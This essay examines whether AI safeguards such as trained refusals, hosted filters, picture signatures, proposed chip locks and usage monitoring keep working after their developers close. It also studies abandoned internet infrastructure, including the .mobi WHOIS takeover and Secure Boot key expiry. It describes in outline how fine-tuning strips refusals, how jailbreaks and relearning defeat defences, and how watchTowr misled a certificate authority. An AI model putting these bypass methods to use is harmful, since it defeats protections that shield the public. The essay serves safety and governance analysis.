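# Whether technical AI safeguards can outlast the institutions that maintain them

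## What does an AI safeguard need in order to keep working?

A technical safeguard for artificial intelligence is a measure meant to stop an AI system, or someone using it, from causing a particular harm. It may be software, as when a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, or it may be built into the hardware. Most safeguards come from the companies that develop AI, and they need people to maintain them. Engineers repair them, while others pay for the servers, hold the cryptographic keys and occasionally defend the safeguards in law. The organisations behind this work are the safeguard's institutions. An institution here means any lasting body or arrangement, from a company or a court to a group of volunteers. Institutions can close or lose interest. If a large AI developer closed tomorrow, which of its safeguards would still work in a week, a year or thirty years?

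What a safeguard needs depends on where it is located and who has to do what to keep it running. Five common or much-discussed kinds show how much these needs vary.

### Five safeguards

The most familiar safeguard is the refusal. Developers have people rate a model's answers, then adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it produces more of what the raters liked. They also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them. The resulting safeguard is stored in the parameters rather than in a separate program, so anyone who copies the model also copies its refusals. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of an expert survey that governments set up in 2023, describe such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters".

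A filter sits outside the model. It suits a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers and is used over the internet. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the company runs both the customer's prompt and the model's answer through classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. The categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each with four levels of severity. If a prompt is above the set level, the customer gets an error message instead of an answer.

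Signatures address a different harm, which is people mistaking a generated or altered picture for a genuine one. The main standard comes from an industry body called C2PA. A camera or image generator attaches a record of where the picture came from, computes a hash (a short code that changes if the picture changes) and signs both with a secret key. According to C2PA, any later modification, deliberate or accidental, breaks the link between picture and record. A viewer's software can detect the break.

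Using AI chips to enforce rules is still only a proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that would put the chip and a second processor inside a tamper-proof case. The second processor would inspect whatever goes in and out and could block computations that break a set of rules.

The last of the five is monitoring of use. A company records what customers do with its model, looks for signs of misuse, and responds by closing accounts or fixing weaknesses. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps customers' data from that model for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

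Developers usually stack several safeguards, a practice called defence in depth. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explains that where one layer fails, another may still hold. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would let through only one in a thousand if their misses were independent. But a company's filters and monitoring share servers, staff and funding, so a single bankruptcy takes away both.

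### Four kinds of support

Upkeep is the continuing work of repairing, updating, testing and paying for a safeguard. Filters need a lot of it because language changes. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how abusive a comment is, needed retraining as new slurs and coded expressions came into use.

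Some safeguards also need key holders, the people or bodies who control the secret keys that a device or program accepts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme for chips that would use keys as temporary passwords. Each key would unlock a fixed amount of computation, after which the operator would need another from a licence provider.

A standards body decides what counts as valid and keeps that decision current. C2PA maintains one list of the authorities whose signing certificates viewers should trust, and another of the time-stamping services that record when a signature was made. C2PA (2025) admits any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets its published policy, so somebody has to check applicants. Replacing a list takes work even when the change is orderly. The interim list from the standard's early years stopped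 accepting entries on 1 January 2026, and C2PA expects the certificates on it to expire eventually.

Legal backing is the law that obliges someone to run a safeguard or protects those who do. Refusals and filters have had little of it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described most risk management by AI developers as voluntary. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a comparison of public rules on AI, finds that duties set by legislation arrive slowly but are durable, while administrative duties arrive quickly but officials can revoke them. That durability is relative, since the same comparison records that the European Union postponed its obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, and that Canada's proposed AI act lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law. Chip rules still need both a statute and technology that has yet to be invented. A US bill to require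 location tracking in advanced chips, introduced in May 2025, was still only a candidate for inclusion in a larger defence act in mid-November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The table sets the five safeguards against these supports. The times in its last column are estimates from how each mechanism works, not measurements.

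| Safeguard | Upkeep | Key holders | Standards bodies | Legal backing | When the loss would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Retraining against new attacks | None | None | Useful, mostly absent | Weeks to months, as new attacks spread |
| Filters on a hosted model | Servers, staff, retraining | None beyond ordinary passwords | None | Useful, mostly absent | Minutes if the servers stop; months if only the retraining stops |
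| Picture signatures | Signing and checking software | Certificate issuers and time-stamping services | C2PA, for its trust lists | Useful | For new pictures, when certificates expire; for old ones, years |
| Chip rules (proposed) | Firmware updates | Whoever signs licences and updates | Whoever settles the rules | Probably essential, since few buyers would choose a lock | At the next expiry date, perhaps within three months |
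| Monitoring of use | Analysts, data storage | None | None | Permission to keep customers' data | The same day |

If a developer closes, its filters and monitoring will probably be gone within a week. The hosted model will be gone too and won't need them, but copies of it may remain in use. A liquidator may sell the model, a thief may already have it, or the developer may have published it as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Of the developer's safeguards, only the model's trained refusals are sure to be included with the copy. After a year, nobody will have trained the model to resist the attacks developed in that time. Signatures on old pictures have the best chance of still working after thirty years, but only if software that can read them still exists and the cryptography remains secure.

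### How support ends

Closure is the simplest way for support to end: the staff leave, the contracts lapse, and whatever needed daily attention stops.

An institution can also stay healthy but lose interest in a safeguard. Perspective is the clearest case among AI filters. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and never charged for it. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied it. In 29 of them, researchers had used it to remove abusive text from language models' training data, and in 61 to evaluate the models themselves. The service ends on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites falling demand for a standalone tool and a shift in its mission to other problems, and it offers no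 direct help with migration. Google is still in business, but its subsidiary is no longer willing to run the free tool, despite its heavy use.

The third possibility is that someone uses a safeguard's support to weaken or remove it. Whoever can update a filter can generally switch it off, and sometimes that is an ordinary product feature. Microsoft, for example, lets customers it has approved disable its content filters entirely. The worry is who else might gain that control, and how quickly. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer in order to comply. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company notice reproduced in Willison (2026), and Anthropic planned to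 begin restoring access the next day. By Anthropic's account, the government was concerned that users had found a way around a safeguard. No one had ordered the company to weaken one. But the episode suggests how quickly a legal order can change a hosted system for all its users, and an order to remove a filter would work the same way.

These endings call for conflicting protections. If the danger is that the keeper disappears or loses interest, the safeguard should be easy for others to take over and modify. If the danger is a hostile order, it is safer that nobody, including the keeper, can modify the safeguard, but then nobody can repair it either.

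### What happens when the support stops

A passive safeguard works without anyone acting, as a speed bump slows cars when no police officer is around. Trained refusals are passive in this sense because they work wherever someone runs the model, without help from the company that trained it. Filters and monitoring are active safeguards, which need continuing operation, just as a lifeguard protects swimmers only while on duty.

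Signatures fall somewhere in between. Making one requires a valid certificate and, for long-term use, a time-stamping service, but checking an old one requires much less. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, the time-stamp proves that the certificate was valid when the device signed the picture, so a viewer's software doesn't need to check online whether it has since been revoked. The active work is done once, at signing, and the signature stays verifiable for as long as viewers have the trust list and trust it.

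The design of an active safeguard also determines what happens when support stops, whether or not its designers thought about it. A safeguard that fails open lets everything through, like the magnetic lock on a fire exit, which releases when the power goes out because a locked exit could kill people. One that fails closed blocks everything, like a car-park barrier that stays down in a power cut.

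Microsoft's filter fails open, meaning that if it is down or too slow, the customer's request still goes to the model and the answer comes back unfiltered. Microsoft attaches an error notice to such answers and advises developers to check for it, so the final check depends on people who may not have read the advice. A company might choose this design because customers notice an outage immediately, while an unfiltered answer is usually harmless and goes unnoticed.

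In the chip proposal, by contrast, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the second processor could require a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and stop the chip from operating if none arrived. If the body that issues updates disappeared, every chip under a three-month rule would stop within three months, including those in legitimate use. The shutdown would prevent the harm, but it would also give every owner of an expensive machine a strong motive to bypass the update requirement.

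Picture signatures don't fit either label well. When a check fails, the viewer may see a warning, but nothing removes the picture. In practice this is closer to failing open, especially since people can strip such records out of a file or forge them, as Bengio and colleagues note in their 2026 edition.

### Intact and effective

A safeguard can remain intact, with nothing removed or altered, and still stop being effective at preventing harm. To outlast its institutions in a useful sense, it must stay effective after their support ends. If another organisation takes over the work of maintaining it, the public may be just as well protected, but the safeguard has not outlasted its institutions in this sense.

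Attackers are the most obvious reason a safeguard can stay in place but stop working. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game in which developers update their models against new attacks and adversaries look for more. One crowd-sourced effort produced over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. In late 2025, by developers' own figures, attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time. Bengio and colleagues also saw some evidence in their 2025 update that bypassing a safeguard was getting cheaper relative to building and maintaining one. Results have improved since. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that allows a wide range of forbidden uses. The company still expects someone to find one eventually, and relies on monitoring to catch it. A copy of the model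 without that monitoring would have the same refusals, but nobody would be checking whether they still worked.

Maintaining a safeguard also changes it. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions or publishing a log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when researchers ran a standard set of test prompts through a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from a toxic rating to a non-toxic one and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number rated toxic by 49 per cent. An outsider could not have told from the scores alone whether the filter had improved or become more lenient. Because a filter becomes outdated without maintenance, the people who rely on it have to trust whoever maintains it.

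A safeguard can also become outdated as models change. A rule that caps the number of operations in a training run can stay in force while developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) counts such efficiency gains among the main threats to any control that works by measuring computation.

Changes in the law can have the same effect even when the technology stays the same. An October 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs and cloud companies to report large clusters of chips. A new administration revoked it in January 2025. Cloud companies still collect most of the relevant figures for billing, as Ansari points out, but the order no longer requires them to report anything.

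Finally, a safeguard can become inadequate because people use AI for more things. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models this mathematically for public administration. A government under pressure to cut costs and delays hands more decisions to AI. If the protections stay fixed, the system can cross a threshold beyond which a later government could gain by exploiting it. This result is a theorem about a simplified government, and it depends on assumptions, including that officials expand the use of AI without adding safeguards to match.

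## Which safeguards stay in an AI model when its developer is gone?

When a developer closes, the safeguards on its servers stop working, but those in a model's weights remain in every copy. How much protection is left depends on how well the developer built safeguards into the weights.

### What ends with the service

A company that hosts a model uses filters, monitoring and checks on its customers. It knows something about each user from their account, may limit some uses to people whose identity it has checked, and can ban those who misuse the model. These safeguards work only because every question passes through the company's computers, so they end when the company switches those computers off.

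Hosting also makes repairs easy. Bengio and colleagues point out that a host can give every user a fix at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can't make anyone install an update.

A stolen copy of a hosted model could outlast the service and its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

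Developers of open-weight models can also publish filters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes guard models, which screen prompts for malicious intent and check the answers. A school that downloads a chatbot may want a guard model. But the guard is a separate program that whoever runs the chatbot can leave out, and someone who wants harmful answers will do so.

### Training a model to refuse

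Trained refusals are passive safeguards, and weights don't wear out. In thirty years, an unaltered copy of the model will refuse the same requests it refused at release, provided someone still has a machine that can run it and nobody has found a phrasing that gets past the refusal.

The bigger weakness is that people can alter the copy. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. Refusal training comes later and changes the model much less. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that such later training typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples, can undo refusal training cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers compromised a model's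 safety training for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, so hosted models share the weakness, but a host can still inspect or delete the altered version.

People can weaken a model's safeguards without intending any harm. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that even fine-tuning on harmless material can destabilise refusals. This is a particular problem for a model whose developer has gone, because fine-tuning is how other people keep an old model useful. A hospital that adapts such a model to its medical notes, or volunteers who teach it a minority language, may weaken its refusals without noticing.

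Deliberate misuse is already common in at least one area. Bengio and colleagues reported that by November 2025, modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### Training a model to resist alteration

A developer might instead try to make the weights themselves resist such changes. In a well-known method that Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model for harm during training, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attempts achieve less. If this worked, every copy would have the protection and nobody would need to maintain it. Qi and colleagues tested the method later that year. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Qi's team and another team found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning. It also made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated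 tasks.

Researchers often measure this kind of resistance in steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences lasted several hundred when other teams tested them. One likely reason is that inventors train a defence against the attacks they have thought of, and an attacker can choose a different one.

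Hossain and colleagues built *TamperBench* to make such tests comparable. They took 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences, including the one from Tamirisa and colleagues. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 trials per kind. To ensure that tampered models were still capable, they counted a result only if the model's score on a general knowledge test had dropped by no more than a tenth. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where a high score meant a specific, convincing answer. All 21 models scored above 0.74 in their worst case, which is the relevant measure because an attacker needs only one method that works. However, all five defended models were versions of a single model with 8 billion parameters, so the same defences might do better on other models.

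*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading safeguards within dozens of steps, even those designed to resist it. The few that held out longer tended to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. The paper suggests it is still worth trying to start resistance training during pretraining and to include a wider range of simulated attacks.

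A newer idea is to block the learning itself. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a method in which the developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject to see which internal switches the learning uses, then sets those switches in the real model so that they barely respond to training. Given how earlier defences fared, relying on this one would be unwise before other teams have tried to break it. Some researchers hope eventually to prove mathematical limits on what an attacker can do to a model, but according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, nobody has yet demonstrated this for the largest models.

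### Leaving dangerous material out

The third approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. The developer filters the training data once, before pretraining, and no one has to maintain the safeguard afterward.

O'Brien and colleagues ran the best-known test of this idea. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), aiming to keep them from learning information related to biological weapons. They measured success with a public set of questions about related but fairly harmless biology, used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

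Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. Any document with at least two of those terms went to a small classifier, which classified the content as harmful or not, so that the filter didn't remove every page that mentioned a pathogen. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8 to 9 per cent of documents in the main training stage. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used in training.

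The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the harder form of the biology test, where a model can't compare the possible answers, they did no better than chance. When the team then trained the finished models on the missing subject, the models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly disabled the other defences the team tested for comparison. This resistance would be useful in an abandoned model that many people adapt for their own purposes.

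But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding a second defence after training helped, but no combination of defences worked when the team both supplied the text and trained the model further.

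How much this matters depends on what the user could do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could find the same information a search tool can, so the model may add little. That is a fair point about a small model that mostly repeats what it has just read. But a more capable model might explain the material, connect several sources and correct the user's mistakes, so its initial lack of knowledge would protect people less.

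Filtering also suits only some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which come from a small share of training documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Filtering is also hard to use against computer crime because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, the coding skills that make a model valuable also help attackers, and few developers would leave them out.

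Even for biology, developers who filter training data must either leave in some dangerous text or remove some useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explains this tradeoff and proposes steering the dangerous knowledge into a particular part of the network during training, so that the developer can delete that part before release.

### How strong is the ignorance?

So far, the evidence suggests that filtering training data works better on larger models, even though they might be expected to fill in the gaps from what they learned elsewhere. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and the effect grew with size. An ordinary model needed only about one seven-thousandth of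 the computation to match the largest filtered model on medical text. When whole documents were filtered instead, it needed about one-thirtieth.

A model trained without certain knowledge can still be taught it later. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained versions with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded proteins from viruses. Again, the filter had more effect on larger models, and undoing it took more computation as the models grew. But even for the largest, restoring the lost performance cost about $80. They estimate that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, so ten thousand steps is still inexpensive, even though it is a big improvement on a few hundred.

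Both estimates assume that the attacker already has the right data, but getting it may be the main obstacle. The biology questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used came from a larger public collection that cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest that good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect. If so, a filtered model stays safe partly because laboratories, journals and governments keep certain information out of circulation. Institutions have to maintain this secrecy, even though the filter itself needs no upkeep. There is little such secrecy for viral proteins, since the excluded sequences came from a public database.

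*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) questions whether filtering training data gives a model much resistance to tampering. Mathematically equivalent sets of weights give identical answers but can learn at different speeds. The team trained the models from *Deep Ignorance* on the filtered-out subject for 293 steps. Starting from its original weights, the filtered model reached 58.5 per cent accuracy on its training questions, compared with 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered model. Starting from an equivalent set of weights, the filtered model reached 69.3 per cent. The team could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one without removing any data.

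They conclude that the resistance was an artefact of how the models were written down. That may go too far. On questions that were not part of the training, the filtered model still trailed by 54 per cent to 60, although with only three runs of each test the gap could be chance. The runs were also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. Their mathematical result is harder to dispute. They constructed an artificial model that contained no information about the forbidden task and still learned it in a single step, so a developer can't treat missing data as proof that a model will be slow to relearn. Filtering is still probably the best of the three approaches for a model that has lost its developer, mainly because harmless fine-tuning doesn't seem to undo it, but it won't delay a determined attacker with the right data for long.

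### Why a safeguard in one model doesn't bind the next

Even a perfect safeguard would protect people only from the model it was in. Another developer can train an equally capable model and leave the dangerous material in the training data, perhaps because filtering seems too expensive or because nobody there considered it.

For a hosted model, the time this takes depends roughly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap using an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap to the best private models could be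 longer, because developers may have had unreleased models that reached the same scores earlier.

Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about four and a half months, based on the length of task that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a somewhat longer gap in skill at hacking and other cybersecurity tasks, which is more relevant to misuse than a general index.

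Even if a company hosts a model with a dangerous new ability and guards it perfectly, the public may be able to download a model of similar general ability within three to seven months. The company's filters would then no longer prevent the harm, even though they were still intact. General ability is an imperfect guide to dangerous knowledge, though, because a model trained on filtered data could match the leading models on most tests and still know very little about viruses. If every open-weight developer filtered its data, dangerous knowledge would spread more slowly than these figures suggest. But Bengio and colleagues found that developers' approaches to reducing risk vary widely, and one capable open-weight model trained on unfiltered data would be enough to spread that knowledge.

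Someone looking for help with a weapon will probably choose the most capable model with weak protections, not an old one. A safeguard in an open-weight model is therefore most useful while that model is among the best available, a period that at the current pace may last months rather than thirty years.

### Many keepers, no recall

Supporters of open weights argue that a model doesn't need its developer to stay around. Gomes emphasises that people can run and adapt an open-weight model without depending on a central provider. Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software, gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a diseased cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, with no signal. The app could keep working if the model's maker closed. Publishing the weights also lets many more people look for flaws and fix them, though Bengio and colleagues caution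 that this doesn't guarantee anyone will. According to Gomes, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted more than two million by 2025, and users were increasingly publishing their own adapted versions.

Gomes also argues that restricting open weights may move risky activity out of sight instead of reducing it. The evidence includes a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. This shows that people evade bans, but it is weaker evidence about open weights, since the employees may well have been using ordinary hosted chatbots. Gomes proposes enforcing rules in the chips that run the models, because the weights themselves can't enforce them.

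One argument against publishing a model is that nobody can take a release back. A site such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but others will already have copies. If volunteers release a version with stronger refusals, anyone who prefers the old one can still use it. It is also not enough to show that each new release adds only a little to the danger from existing models, because many small additions can become a large one.

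Which argument is stronger depends on whether the person running the model wants the safeguard. A hospital wants its model to decline questions it can't answer reliably, and a school wants its chatbot to stay polite. Open weights make these protections more likely to last, because a community can maintain them instead of a single company that might close. But someone planning an attack wants the safeguard gone, and maintainers can't impose it on that person's copy. Open weights therefore preserve the model much better than they preserve its safeguards against the most serious kinds of misuse.

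A developer's last chance to prevent such misuse is therefore before release. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving auditors full access first, or releasing the weights to progressively larger groups. When OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, it reported that versions it had fine-tuned for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability. That result was reassuring only about the attacks and data OpenAI had at the time. If someone gets more harmful capability out of the same weights in 2030, OpenAI will not be able to withdraw them.

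## What happens to security services that nobody looks after?

After a company closes, its customers' software continues to use the company's server addresses and accept the company's keys until somebody changes the software. If a stranger takes over an old address before then, the software may accept the stranger's answers as if they came from the company. The best-documented cases come from ordinary internet security, which has had more time than AI to accumulate abandoned services.

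### The old .mobi directory

Every domain name ends in a top-level domain such as .com, .org or .mobi, and each top-level domain is run by an organisation called a registry. Many top-level domains have a server that answers WHOIS queries, which look up who registered a domain. According to *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* (2024), an account of the case by the security company watchTowr, software has no standard way to find the right server. An organisation called IANA publishes a list, and programmers usually copy the addresses into their software by hand because they rarely change.

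Some years ago the .mobi registry moved its WHOIS server to a new address. The old address used the domain dotmobiregistry.net, whose registration seems to have lapsed in December 2023. People rent domain names rather than own them, so anyone could then take over the old one.

watchTowr's staff were in Las Vegas for a security conference, looking for flaws in programs that read WHOIS answers. Exploiting such a flaw normally requires control of a WHOIS server, which seemed out of reach for all but the most skilled attackers. Then they noticed that the old .mobi domain was for sale and bought it for $20. On 30 August 2024 they set up a server at the old address to see whether anything would contact it.

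Within hours the server had received queries from more than 76,000 internet addresses. By 4 September, about 135,000 systems had sent it about 2.5 million queries. Some came from government mail servers, probably because spam filters often look up a sender's domain. Others came from security companies. The server listed watchTowr as the owner of every domain anyone looked up, so VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files, showed watchTowr as the owner of bbc.mobi.

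A hostile owner could have made spam filters reject genuine messages, or used the queries to work out who was receiving mail from .mobi addresses. Old versions of the program phpWhois had the address of the old .mobi WHOIS server written into them, and because of a flaw that had been public since 2015, they would have run commands hidden in the server's answers.

### What watchTowr proved about certificates

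The most serious discovery concerned certificate authorities, the companies that check whether an applicant controls a domain and then sign a certificate to confirm it. Browsers come with a list of authorities they accept, and they use the certificate to distinguish a bank's real website from a copy. A criminal with a false certificate and a way to divert the bank's traffic could impersonate the bank without triggering a browser warning.

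In 2024, a certificate authority could check an applicant by looking up the domain in WHOIS and emailing a link to the owner's address listed there. If somebody clicked the link, the authority accepted that the applicant controlled the domain. This check was only as reliable as the WHOIS server.

watchTowr tested it by applying for a certificate for microsoft.mobi. Entrust, one of the authorities, was using the current server and offered to send the link only to addresses at Microsoft. Another, GlobalSign, reported that it couldn't read the WHOIS record. The team guessed that GlobalSign was using the old server and that their record was in the wrong format. They copied the layout of the genuine record, put in their own email address and tried again. This time GlobalSign offered to send the link to watchTowr.

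They stopped there, because issuing a false certificate would itself have been a security incident. They had shown that a large authority, GlobalSign, would let a stranger receive the verification email, but not that it would then issue a certificate. watchTowr also wrote that numerous authorities were using its server, but it demonstrated the fault only at GlobalSign. Its claim to have undermined the process for all of .mobi is still plausible, because a browser accepts a certificate from any authority on its list, and one careless authority can therefore put every .mobi site at risk.

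### How the industry responded

According to the company's incident report, *GlobalSign* (Bonjean, 2024), GlobalSign learned of the problem when a journalist from the technology site Ars Technica emailed its press office on the evening of 9 September. Within five hours, staff had confirmed the fault and stopped issuing .mobi certificates. They checked the existing ones and found none that the company had issued wrongly.

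They also found that GlobalSign's addresses for other WHOIS servers were out of date. In all, 264 certificates across 14 top-level domains depended on checks that the company could no longer trust, and it revoked them all by 13 September.

This happened because GlobalSign kept its own list of WHOIS servers, largely to immediately support new top-level domains from a sister company, and had no process for updating it when IANA's list changed. Copying IANA's list more often would have helped, but not enough. Tyrel (2024), in *Sources of Domain Contact Information?*, asked other authorities on a Mozilla mailing list where they got their addresses. The security researcher Hanno Böck replied that IANA's list included dead servers for 17 top-level domains. He concluded that no reliable source existed and that the industry couldn't safely use WHOIS for these checks without one.

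GlobalSign came to much the same view. It switched off its automated WHOIS checks on 11 September. It also endorsed a ballot at the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that writes the rules for certificates, to end the use of WHOIS for finding a domain's contacts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the ShadowServer Foundation, a non-profit security group, helped watchTowr make the old domain safe. It now points to ShadowServer's machines, which pass on the correct WHOIS answers.

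### Abandoned cloud storage

The same thing can happen to storage. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later*, published in February 2025, concerns Amazon's "buckets", online folders whose unique names anyone can register after the owner deletes the folder. For a little over $400, the team registered and ran about 150 buckets that governments, companies and software projects had abandoned. In two months the buckets received more than 8 million requests, including requests for software updates, from the networks of NASA, armed forces and banks. An attacker could have answered with malicious software. Schneier on Security's *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets* adds that the original developers could no longer send a fix, because they had used the bucket to distribute fixes.

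### Secure Boot and its expired keys

In the .mobi case, the old owner had left and a stranger could take its place. Secure Boot, a protection built into most modern PCs, still has its main maintainer, Microsoft, but some machines can no longer receive Microsoft's updates.

When a PC starts, it runs its firmware, the software built into the motherboard, which then loads Windows or another operating system. Malicious software that gets in at this stage runs before most of the computer's defences, so Secure Boot checks each program's signature before letting it run.

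Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) explains the chain of keys behind these checks. The platform key, which usually belongs to the PC's manufacturer, is the machine's root key. The key enrollment keys below it typically include one of Microsoft's. Anyone who holds a key enrollment key can change the firmware's list of accepted certificates and programs, as well as its list of revocations, which make the firmware reject a program even if its signature is valid.

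For more than a decade, Windows PCs relied on the same set of Microsoft certificates, issued in 2011. They expired in stages in 2026.

| 2011 certificate | What it was for | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | Signing changes to the two lists, including revocations | 24 June 2026 |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | Signing other companies' boot programs and the firmware of add-in hardware | 27 June 2026 |
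| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | Signing the program that starts Windows | 19 October 2026 |

A PC still starts after its Secure Boot certificates expire. According to Microsoft, programs signed with an old certificate remain trusted on any machine that still has that certificate on its list. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that a PC without the 2023 replacements continues to receive ordinary Windows updates, but not new protection for the start-up process, including revocations. A November 2026 update to Richard Hicks' *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026* (2025), a guide for administrators, confirms that such machines were still starting normally after all three expiry dates had passed.

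Secure Boot keeps blocking and accepting the same programs as it did after its last update, so it fails neither open nor closed. Failing closed would have been worse for most owners, since Cybersecurity Dive reports that the replacement affects more than a billion devices. But a safeguard that no longer gets updates weakens as people find flaws in programs it still accepts.

Secure Boot was already letting flawed programs run while the old keys were in force. Microsoft signs small programs called shims so that Linux, an alternative to Windows, can start on a PC with Secure Boot. The shim project's developers fixed several flaws over the years, but some companies had made their own versions and never updated them. According to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, those versions would run even on a fully updated PC because nobody had revoked their signatures.

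The security company ESET found 11 of these shims. At least one dated from 2013, according to Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026), which blames Microsoft for failing to revoke them. An attacker could use one to bypass Secure Boot completely. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft revoked them in its June 2026 updates, about two weeks before its old key for signing revocations expired. When researchers find the next bad shim, a PC without the new key won't receive the revocation.

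### Which PCs missed the replacement?

There seems to be no public count of the PCs that missed the new Secure Boot certificates. In June 2026, Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is now automatically rolling out the Secure Boot 2023 certificate* reported that the "vast majority" of supported consumer PCs for which Microsoft had diagnostic data either had the new certificates or would get them automatically. That is encouraging, but it excludes PCs that are too old for support, send Microsoft no data, or belong to businesses. Eclypsium, which has an interest in the matter because it sells firmware security, says most large organisations can't tell which of their machines still have the 2011 key, because ordinary security scanners don't read that part of the firmware. If it is right, that would help explain why there is no count.

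The reasons some machines couldn't take the update are clearer. Microsoft says many PCs made since 2024 came with the new certificates. Older ones need Windows to write them into the firmware, and some can't accept them until the manufacturer updates the firmware, which it may do only for models it still supports. According to Windows OS Hub, PCs with the final version of Windows 10 receive the certificates automatically only if their owners have enrolled in Microsoft's extended updates. In July, Collins (2026) reported in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* that Microsoft had held back an update because it was failing on some Windows 11 PCs.

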